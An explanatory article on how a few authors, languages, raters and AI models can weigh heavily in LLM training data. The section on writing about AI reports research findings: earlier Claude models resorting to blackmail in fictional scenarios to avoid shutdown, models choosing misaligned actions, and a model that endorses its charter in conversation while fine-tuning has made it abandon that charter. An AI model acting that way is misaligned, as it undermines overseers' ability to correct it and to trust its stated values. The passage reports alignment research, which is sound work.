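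Odd tokens can also be very common in training. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes groups of ethically concerning words in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a Chinese model, and concludes from the model's weights that these words were over-represented in training. Researchers are also still working on glitch tokens, which were too rare in training. *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing them in finished models by changing how the tokenizer splits the surrounding text.

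Larger vocabularies may preserve more traces of individual sources. Jain and colleagues built tokenizers from random halves of a set of 4,133 websites in C4, then used rare tokens to guess which sites each tokenizer had included. Their method ranked an included site above an excluded one 75% of the time with a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens and 87.5% of the time with 200,000, compared with 50% for random guessing. However, each tokenizer's training data came from only about 2,000 sites, so a typical site supplied a much larger share of the data than it would in a sample from the whole web.

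### Names without views

These findings do not mean that the counters influenced the opinions a model expresses. Their six names make up about 0.01% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and the odd replies appeared when someone entered one of the names. The counters' comments were mostly numbers, so a model could learn few opinions from them. The leading explanation for the odd replies is that the models trained on very little of what the counters wrote, which, if true, would also have limited their influence.

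## Languages and subjects with few writers

Someone who published a million words a year for 30 years would supply only about 0.0007% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. If they wrote in a language with little text online, however, they could supply most of the text in that language. Suppose the writer's share of the corpus is $s$, all of it in one language, and that language makes up a fraction $g$ of the corpus. The writer's conditional share is

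$$c = \frac{s}{g}.$$

More than 30 million people speak Yoruba, mainly in West Africa. Akpobi (2024), in *Yankari*, describes a Yoruba dataset built from 13 websites that has only 30.4 million tokens. Imagine a corpus the size of Olmo 3's in which the only Yoruba text is Yankari and the prolific writer's 40 million tokens. Yoruba would make up about 0.0012% of the corpus and the writer about 0.0007%, so the writer would supply 57% of the Yoruba. (If Akpobi's tokens are whole words, the figure is closer to half.)

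The real dataset depends heavily on a few websites:

| Website | Type | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| yo.wikipedia.org | Encyclopedia | 16,809 | 32.7% |
| alaroye.org | News | 10,535 | 20.5% |
| bbc.com | News | 8,252 | 16.1% |
| awikonko.com.ng | Blog | 5,438 | 10.6% |
| yoruba.von.gov.ng | News | 2,542 | 4.9% |

These five supply 85% of the documents, and the effective number of websites is about 5.2. Akpobi's decision to leave out religious texts and suspected machine translations caused some of this concentration.

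Narrowing the subject can raise a conditional share further. Another of the 13 sites, a WordPress blog with 4.5% of the documents, is the only one Akpobi lists under sports. If one person writes that blog, they may have written most of Yankari's text on sport, depending on how much sport the news sites cover.

### Bible translations and Wikipedia

In many smaller languages, most of the available text comes from Bible translators and Wikipedia editors. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) sorts text from 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 1,868 combinations of language and script. (A language written in two scripts counts twice.) In 1,320 of these, or about 70%, more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Bible sites account for most of that share.

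To measure this, the researchers counted the documents from each domain in each smaller language, then averaged the results across languages to find recurring domains. They labelled the most common ones by hand and found 39 Bible-related domains and four belonging to Wikipedia and its sister projects. The true figure would be higher if the list missed any Bible sites, but the list also includes all of jw.org, where the Jehovah's Witnesses publish magazines as well, which could make the figure too high.

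The figure counts documents, so it doesn't show what fraction of the words is scripture. Many of the collections are also tiny. Of the 1,868 combinations, 642 have 100 documents or fewer, and only 203 have at least 10,000.

Language identification software may cause some of the pattern. Penedo and colleagues point out that the Bible is often the only clean text available for training it. The software may therefore recognize a psalm more reliably than a football report in the same language, and could miss other writing online.

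A model that learns a language mainly from scripture is trained on a lot of formal, religious, translated text and few examples of how people write to each other. There may also be very few translators. If five people translated 60% of the text in a language, the chance $h$ that two tokens have the same author is at least $0.6^2/5 = 0.072$, so the effective number of authors is below 14, even if thousands of other people wrote the rest.

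Wikipedia doesn't guarantee a wide range of authors either. In 2020 it emerged that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written a large part of the Scots Wikipedia. A model trained on it would have learned one person's guess at the language. Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish Sverker Johansson, generated most of the articles in the Cebuano and Waray Wikipedias, both in languages of the Philippines, by filling templates with facts from databases. Their article counts make these Wikipedias look much richer than they are.

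Someone who wrote much of a small Wikipedia could also influence which of other people's pages get into a corpus. FineWeb2's developers based some of their quality filters on each language's Wikipedia, for example by choosing a threshold that would remove 10% of it. They also required every document to contain at least two words from a list of the language's common words. Some Wikipedias contained so much English that English words ended up on these lists.

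### Text in the wrong language

Many early collections for small languages contained little text in the language they were labeled as. In *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer and colleagues checked samples from 205 single-language collections in five public datasets, including OSCAR and mC4. At least 15 of the collections had no usable text.

Even a very accurate classifier can fill a small language's collection with pages in other languages, because it makes many mistakes on a large crawl. Suppose a crawl contains 10,000 pages in a small language and 100 million in a similar large one. If the classifier mislabels 0.1% of the large language's pages as the small language, it adds 100,000 wrong pages to the small language's collection. Even if it finds all 10,000 real ones, 91% of the collection will be in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report that the actual share sometimes exceeds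 90%.

To address this, they used a classifier that covers 1,880 languages and has separate labels for common kinds of junk, and they set a different confidence threshold for each language. About a third of the languages still showed signs of contamination. For these, they removed documents containing none of the language's typical words, unless the web address suggested that the document belonged. In a manual check of three languages, the share of correctly labelled documents rose by almost 30% for some.

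Mislabelling is still a problem. FineWeb2 has 506 million words labelled Middle High German, a form of German that died out around 1500, and only slightly more labelled Welsh (523 million). Much of the text labelled Middle High German is probably something else.

Duplication and odd subject matter can also distort a small collection. Akpobi examined Wura, an earlier dataset with about 68,000 Yoruba documents, and found the word "asteroidi" (asteroid) in 18% of it. Mass-produced encyclopedia entries are a likely cause, though Akpobi didn't trace them. Cleaning and removing duplicates left 17,103 documents, which the paper describes as 45% of the original, although it is 25% of 68,000.

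### A small source with a large vocabulary

Pashto, which about 60 million people speak, has far more text available than Yoruba. *PashtoCorp* (Rahman, 2026) combines 39 sources into a corpus of 1.25 billion words. But two broadcasters funded by the US government, Azadi Radio and Voice of America, supply a third of its 2.81 million documents.

A collection of 16,867 PDF books and reports adds the most vocabulary to the corpus. It makes up only 0.6% of the documents but contains 2.2 million distinct word forms that appear in no other source, or 35% of the corpus's vocabulary. News radio makes up more than a third of the documents, but removing it would shrink the vocabulary by only 0.9%.

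The contrast is less extreme than it sounds, because the PDFs are long and hold about 7% of the words. Some of the extra word forms may also not be Pashto. Digitization errors can create new "words", and Rahman's language filter checks only that at least 70% of a document's tokens are in Arabic script, which Persian, Urdu and Arabic also use.

Rahman also measured influence by removing one group of sources at a time and training a small model on what remained. Without Wikipedia, which makes up 0.7% of the documents, the model's score for recognizing names of people, places and organizations fell from about 20% to 10.3%. Rahman concludes that Wikipedia is the most important source for this task.

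That conclusion is shaky. The test has only 100 training sentences, and Rahman ran each removal once. Before any extra training on Pashto, the same starting model averaged 13%, 19% and 43% in three sets of runs on this task, so a drop of ten points could easily be due to chance. The tests of how well the model predicts Pashto text are probably more reliable. In those tests, removing Wikipedia also did more harm than removing news radio, but the difference was small.

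### Writing about AI and its dangers

A specialist subject, like a small language, can depend on a few writers. Much of the writing about whether AI systems might deceive people or seek power comes from a few online communities, such as the forum LessWrong, and from research organizations' blogs, though no one seems to have measured their share. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) based a test on texts about these dangers, and most of the questions came from six sources. The paper used 135 blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts, plus *AI 2027*, a long scenario about AI getting out of control. The essayist Joe Carlsmith wrote 25 of these 136 texts.

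Some researchers worry that this writing could cause the behaviour it warns about. A model might learn from it that AI systems tend to misbehave, and then misbehave when told that it is an AI system. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, called for experiments to test the idea. He told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that it was still "pretty hypothetical".

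Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they replaced writing about AI with repeats of other documents. The other two got ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

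They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The synthetic documents described situations from the questions based on articles, but not from those based on a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

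| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing writing about AI made a clear difference, and ignorance alone doesn't explain it, since a model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time. But the result can't be attributed to LessWrong or any other community, because the filter was broad. For example, it removed every document that mentioned OpenAI or "large language models", and every document that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a news report about a university discussion of military ethics.

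The documents about badly behaved AI had surprisingly little effect. They totaled about 5.5 billion tokens, nearly 140 times the output of the prolific writer in the Yoruba example, but raised misalignment by only six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others.

This supports one of the main objections to the hypothesis. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* applies the drop-in-the-ocean argument to stories about AI. The organization wrote *AI 2027*, so it has a stake in the answer. The experiment suggests that one more story would make little difference, as the objection claims, but that the whole body of writing about AI does seem to matter.

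AI Futures Project adds that if the effect proves serious, companies should filter their data instead of asking people to stop writing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also proposes filtering out "AI doom" text but warns that this could make models less capable. In the experiment, the model trained on filtered data scored slightly lower, averaging 48% on seven ability tests compared with 49% for the ordinary model.

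Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked better than filtering, and it didn't require many tokens. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of these documents to one model's data in the last 1% of training before post-training. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, almost as low as the 13.2% for a model that had seen ten times as many of these documents throughout training. When and how developers use a text can therefore matter more than its share of the corpus.

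Post-training made the effect of the bad examples even less clear, because the model that had seen extra documents about badly behaved AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Each version of the training data was also used in only one full training run, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world.

### Do the effects last?

In March 2026, OpenAI tested the same synthetic documents on a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini. The company's paper, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, describes three versions of the model. During midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, one version got about 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another got the same amount about badly behaved AI, and the third got neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety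 training.

On the multiple-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on the two sets of documents generally behaved similarly, and as well as or better than the model that had seen neither set. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model that had seen the bad examples did better than the one that had seen the good ones. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

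OpenAI suggests, as one explanation, that the documents make AI safety more prominent to the model, however the stories end. If so, whether people write about AI misbehaviour may matter more than whether they are pessimistic about it. But 340 million tokens may have been too few, and other kinds of documents might work better.

Anthropic reports better results in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Some earlier Claude models had resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where engineers were about to shut them down. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They also report that improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results.

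Kutasov and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to expect bad behaviour from AI systems mainly through science fiction. The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". These experiments don't establish that science fiction was the cause, because good stories could reduce blackmail whatever caused it. A direct test would be to retrain the model without the science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues also think the behaviour appeared because Claude's safety training had covered conversations but not tasks in which it used tools.

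Later training can also override what a model learned from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules. They then showed it 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice and the cheapest choice later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

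The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew over the fair one. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking about its values wouldn't have revealed the change.

The 164 examples contained between 45,000 and 80,000 tokens, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. The documents they overrode contained at least 2,000 times as much text. The result comes from an artificial task, and the researchers ran most versions only once, but the effect also appeared in smaller models and with different amounts of midtraining.

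## Small groups of raters and machine-written text

The 164 examples that overrode the dispatcher's charter came late in training, when a small amount of text can have a large effect. Chatbot post-training also happens late, and its data come from far fewer sources than a web crawl does, including small teams of paid raters and language models.

### The three steps of post-training

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, developers train the language model to imitate good answers to prompts. Next, people compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers to prompts score higher. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model produced in the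 first step.

If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Let $\pi_0$ be the model after the example answers and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If reinforcement learning reached its theoretical optimum, the final model would give each answer a probability proportional to

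$$\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and raters prefer the first one 60% of the time, or by odds of 1.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, training to the optimum raises those odds to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the model gives the first answer 98% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the example shows how a modest preference among a few raters can lead a model to give the same answer almost every time.

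Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. It is designed to reach the same optimum as methods that use one.

Post-training needs much less data than pretraining. The smaller Olmo 3 Think, which reasons step by step before it answers, was trained on about 2.3 million example answers, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). Even if the example answers averaged 10,000 tokens, they would make up only 0.4% of the pretraining mix. The model can already write by this point, and post-training mainly changes which of its possible answers it gives. The data also cost more per token, because someone has to write, generate or rate each example for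 the purpose.

### How many people do the rating

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. If they split the work equally, each did 2.5% of it, about 70 times the Washington Post's share of C4.

OpenAI also chose the contractors partly for agreeing with its own researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time, and it scored candidates' answers to sensitive prompts. Raters on an earlier project in 2019 received about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had made. The opinions of 40 raters are therefore not necessarily independent.

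Comparable counts for current commercial models are hard to find, but research datasets give some idea of what is possible. PRISM is a public collection of judgements of chatbot answers by 1,500 people from 75 countries. *PEBS* (2026) trained and tested a reward model on 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 of them. The average participant supplied about 19 comparisons, or 0.07% of the total.

The number of raters matters more when raters differ more from one another. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between possible actions in various scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Raters of different nationalities, ages and genders were similarly likely to choose actions that showed a particular trait. But groups can have similar averages even when the individuals within them disagree.

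*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of individual raters can therefore matter even if demographic groups agree on average. The standard method treats such disagreement as noise around one fixed preference, so a reward model may learn a team's inconsistent ratings as a firm preference.

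Other models did much of this work for Olmo 3. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated the 2.3 million example answers for the Think version, so the effective number of authors is at most two. The Instruct version, which answers directly, was trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A GPT model also judged some of its preference pairs.

### The lighthouse stories

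When asked for a story, chatbots often write about a lighthouse keeper named Elias. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to find out where these stories come from. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small version of Olmo 3 five variations on "Write a story", using each prompt 1,000 times per model. This produced 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words.

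A language model then extracted the characters' first names, the settings and the professions. Hamilton and Mimno kept words that at least half of the models used and looked for a cutoff between the most common words and the rest. This left 11 words: Elias, Mara, Elara, lighthouse, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of them appears in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" is in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. More than half of Claude's stories have the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

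Hamilton and Mimno report little difference between models. This is true of the overall pattern, but the names differed from model to model. Gemini used "Elias" about 12 times as often as any other model. Nearly all uses of "Mara" came from GPT, and nearly all uses of "Elara" came from Olmo.

Only Olmo 3 of the four models has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched its data. They also compared the stories with 2,700 contemporary English novels. The table shows how often five of the words appear per million words. It uses Olmo's stories instead of the average for all four models because the search covers only Olmo's data.

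| Word | Novels | Fiction in Olmo's web data | Stories in Olmo's post-training data | Stories Olmo wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or web fiction, so post-training is a plausible source for them. The case is weaker for lighthouses, because the word is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in novels, yet Olmo uses it almost 200 times as often as those stories do.

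A classifier identified 78,958 stories in the post-training data, and only 3,053 of them (3.9%) contain any of the 11 words. Fewer still are about lighthouse keepers, since the 11 words include ordinary ones such as "baker" and "mayor". The 3.9% share is still higher than in people's own writing. In 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum, the counts for the individual words add up to at most 1.4% of the stories.

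The words become more common in the later steps. They appear in 3.0% of the stories among the example answers, 8.0% of those that the preference data marks as better, and 10.9% of those for reinforcement learning. (The counts by step add up to 3,010, slightly below the reported total.)

Three quarters of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, or from datasets based on it. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) identified 195,271 English conversations in WildChat involving fiction and found that 2% of the users who requested fiction accounted for more than 80% of these conversations. They estimate that the English conversations came from 10,082 users in all, so the 2% is at most about 200 people. Participation is unequal here too, but these users wrote the requests and a model wrote the stories.

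Those users' tastes probably influenced Olmo's data to some extent, although nobody has checked how many of their requests its developers kept. But those tastes don't explain the lighthouses, because only 2.6% of the WildChat-derived stories contain any of the 11 words, and much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction, crude humour or adult material.

Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training taught the models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which left safer stories like the ones about Elias. That can't be the whole explanation, since many of the 96% of stories without any of the 11 words must also be harmless. It doesn't explain why the models would favour lighthouses over other harmless subjects, such as a lost dog.

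A slight preference among raters might be enough to make a rare subject common. Suppose 4% of a model's stories were about lighthouses before preference training, and raters preferred them to other stories 58% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, their share would rise to 51% under the formula above. This shows only that such an increase is possible, because nobody has measured whether raters prefer stories about lighthouses.

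Hamilton and Mimno found stories that contain the words, but they did not show that those stories caused the habit, and they leave the cause to future work. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes their lighthouse study as an end-to-end attribution of the pattern to its source documents. Showing the cause would require training Olmo without the 3,053 stories and seeing whether the lighthouses disappeared. An easier first step would be to request stories from the versions of Olmo that its developers saved after each training stage, since Hamilton and Mimno tested only a finished model. Neither experiment would establish the cause in Claude, Gemini or GPT, whose training data is secret.

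404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (2026) reports that stories about a character named Elias Thorne are also appearing outside chatbots, in self-published books, on YouTube and on fake news sites. If crawlers collect these stories, later models may train on them.

### Language models as prolific authors

The prolific writer in the earlier examples would supply less than three millionths of a 15-trillion-token corpus. A language model can write far more than that, and a substantial amount of machine-written text is already on the web.

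Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used a detector to look for signs of AI authorship in 490,000 English-language pages, 10,000 from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of the pages showed such signs. In January 2026, the rate was 9.4% for .com addresses, 4.6% for .org, and about 1% for .edu and .gov.

Among the July 2026 pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. That figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of the pages in a typical snapshot carry a date in their code. It is therefore based on at most about 1,500 pages, and dated pages may not be typical of the web. Pew Research Center notes that a separate study of newly published websites, using Internet Archive data, also found 35%.

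The detector gives each page a score from 0 (entirely human) to 1 (entirely AI), and Pew counted any page that scored at least 0.2. The total therefore includes pages that people wrote and a model edited. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. If it still wrongly flags human-written pages at that rate and catches every page with AI text, the true share in July 2026 was about 9%.

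As a check, Pew ran 62,370 pages through a commercial detector from the same company, Pangram. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because both classify most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 out of a possible 1. The upward trend over time is more reliable than the classification of any one page.

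Only a few models may have written the 9% of pages that are AI-generated. If three models each wrote a third of these pages, and the pages were of average length, each model would supply 3% of the text. That is more than any website supplies to C4 and about 10,000 times as much as the prolific human writer. Together, the three models would keep the effective number of authors below about 370, however many people wrote the other 91%.

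Whether a model should count as one author depends on what is being measured. Users supply it with different facts, opinions and instructions, but the wording is more likely to come from the model. Even separate models can produce the same wording. KQED describes a study by Liwei Jiang in which nearly all the models, Chinese and American, used a river as a metaphor for time.

AI-written wording has probably also reached collections that developers value for their human expertise. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) tracked 56 words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "furthermore", in 3.8 million answers on 170 Stack Exchange sites. By spring 2023, the share of answers containing these words was about 14% above its earlier trend. Liu also tracked 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, and none rose by more than about 7%.

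Use of the words rose about 29% compared with the ordinary lists on the third of sites where people had edited answers least before ChatGPT, but did not rise on the most edited third. Liu could not observe who used a model, so some of the increase could come from people who picked up the words elsewhere. Either way, two sites that make up equal shares of a corpus could contain very different amounts of machine-influenced writing.

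Pew's figures describe the raw crawl, and filtering could raise or lower them. The DCLM classifier, for example, was trained to recognise good text partly from conversations with GPT-4, so it might favour AI-written pages. Developers also deliberately add synthetic text to pretraining data, as in the experiments with stories about well-behaved AI. In post-training, they use some models' outputs and ratings to train others. One company's model can therefore influence another's in both stages, and deleting AI-written pages from the crawl would prevent only some of that influence. Developers differ in what they disclose about their use of synthetic text.

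### Does machine-written text reduce variety?

The strongest evidence that it can comes from post-training. Karouzos and colleagues asked 13 versions of Olmo 3 for 16 answers to each prompt in 15 kinds of task, then measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety remained after each step:

| Version | After example answers | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
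|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while training on the two teachers' answers. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model and recovered part of the loss when it trained on answers from more sources. This suggests that training on few authors reduces variety, but the two sets of examples also differ in subject and format. The models that went straight to reinforcement learning, without example answers or preference pairs, kept 93% of their variety on average.

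Some loss of variety is an intended result of training, since a model that stops giving wrong answers gives fewer different answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, just 38% of the loss in variety remained on one set of programming problems. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% remained, so most of the loss there came from a narrower range of acceptable answers.

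Language models can produce some of the variety their writing usually lacks, according to *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026). For the study, 16 models wrote 1.1 million poems. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The most common 1% of words made up 46% to 62% of each model's word use, compared with 25% in a collection of published poems. But even the model with the smallest range rhymed almost 3,800 different words. The comparison with published poems may exaggerate the difference, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems and the human collection has only 1,442. A larger collection contains more rare words, so its top 1% includes more words.

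Different instructions can bring some of the variety back. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name, which is nearly the same as the sum of squared shares $H$. Across 20 models it averaged 7.3%, which is what you would get from about 14 equally common names. Banning the favourite names led the models to overuse new ones. Names varied more when the model wrote each story with blanks for the names and suggested several sets to fill them, and a program then favoured the sets with less-used names. This cut the chance to 0.4%, or about 250 equally common names. Most people who publish AI-written stories probably don't use a method like this.

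*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) summarizes earlier research showing that training each generation of models on the output of the last can degrade them and make them lose the rarer parts of the original data. Researchers call this model collapse.

Chance alone can cause such losses. Suppose a corpus has $n$ texts and $k$ of them mention some detail. A model learns the corpus perfectly and writes $n$ new texts, which replace the old ones. The probability that none of them mentions the detail is

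$$\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)^n \approx e^{-k}.$$

A detail mentioned in ten texts has only a 0.005% chance of disappearing from the corpus, but a detail mentioned in one text has a 37% chance, no matter how large the corpus is. A later model can't recover a detail that no remaining text contains. Subjects that only one person wrote about would therefore be the first to lose details.

The main reply, from Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues in 2024, is that developers can add synthetic text to their existing human text instead of replacing it, so the original mention stays in the data. Adding describes web corpora better than replacing does, because Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots and developers combine many of them. It gives less protection to subjects that arose after 2022, because they have no large stock of earlier human writing.

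People may also start to write more like the models. Thejaswi and colleagues represent this with a formula in which a writer who would prefer to use some feature of style at rate $r$ ends up using it at rate

$$p = (1-\lambda)\,r + \lambda q,$$

where $q$ is the model's rate and $\lambda$ is the pressure to conform. Suppose one writer would use a certain phrase in 10% of texts and another in 30%, while the model uses it in 60%. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the writers end up at 35% and 45%, and the difference between them halves.

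If developers keep retraining the model on what the two writers produce, giving both equal weight, the model's rate settles at 20% and the writers end up at 15% and 25%, still ten points apart. Under these assumptions, recursive training changes the style that people converge on without bringing them closer together. If each writer instead has a model that learns mainly from their own writing, more of the original variety can survive. Thejaswi and colleagues tested these results only in simulations, and how strongly real writers conform is an open question.

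## How far a small share of text can change a model

The surest way to measure influence, as defined earlier, would be to retrain the model without the writer's work. Researchers call the effect of removing a single text $z$ its leave-one-out influence. They often measure it by how probable the model finds a sentence $q$, such as the correct answer to a question:

$$I(z) = \log p_D(q) - \log p_{D \setminus z}(q),$$

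where $p_D$ and $p_{D \setminus z}$ are the probabilities from models trained with and without $z$. A positive value means that the text made $q$ more likely.

An author can have a lot of influence on a model even if no single one of their texts has any. Suppose a model learns a fact only if at least ten documents contain it, and twelve do. Removing any one document leaves eleven, so no single document has any influence. But if one author wrote five of the twelve, removing all five leaves seven, and the model never learns the fact.

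OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, trained on about 3.2 billion documents, so measuring the influence of each one by removing it and retraining would take about 3.2 billion more training runs. Even one removal needs many runs, because a model's random starting values and the order of its training text change the result each time, often by more than removing a single document would. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on estimating influence faster, checked the effect of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of GPT-2 small. This took 2,550 runs, because each of the 50 repetitions trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example.

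### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a text without any retraining. With $n$ training texts, the estimate is

$$I(z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z.$$

The gradient $g_z$ lists how a small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers would affect its error on text $z$, and $g_q$ does the same for the sentence $q$. If the same changes reduce both errors, training on $z$ probably helped the model predict $q$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the model's error on the whole corpus rises as those numbers move away from their trained values.

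This approximation works well for simple models. For example, a model might only average the positions of 1,000 essays on a yes-or-no question, of which 200 argue for yes (1) and 800 for no (0). The average is 0.2. Removing one "yes" essay lowers it to 199/999, a drop of 0.000801, and the approximation gives 0.000800. With a million essays in the same proportions, the drop would be about a thousand times smaller, which illustrates the drop-in-the-ocean argument.

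The formula assumes that training has reached a point of minimum error, but developers usually stop training language models earlier. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers would also have 49 quintillion entries, so researchers use rough approximations of it.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence estimates pick out the right texts. They trained small models with and without the sentences that contained a certain feature, and kept the test items that only the model trained on all the sentences got right. For these items, they checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest estimated influence had the feature. With the best method, 86% did for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself".

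The methods did poorly on facts. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. Most of the others were still related to the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one of the two parts.

Popular facts can also be harder to trace, because many documents contain them. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that they knew which documents it had learned each one from. TRAK, a well-known attribution method, recovered about 90% of the documents when each fact appeared in only one, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. BM25, a search-engine formula that scores shared words, did well throughout, although the invented names made its task easier. Changing how the methods scored individual words raised their recovery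 by 35 to 72 percentage points.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) scores a whole source by averaging the estimated influence of its documents. An average may suit a buyer comparing the quality of two sources, but a writer's total influence also depends on how much they wrote. Neither an average nor a sum of leave-one-out scores would detect the joint effect of the five documents in the earlier example.

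### Text matching

A simpler approach is to search the corpus for phrases that the model produces. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion training tokens in about 4.5 seconds per response. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest word-for-word matches, keeps those with the least common words, retrieves up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by how well they match the conversation.

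A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from that document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matched documents as causes or even as supporting evidence. If a thousand pages contain the same sentence about Seattle's Space Needle, removing the page displayed would probably change nothing.

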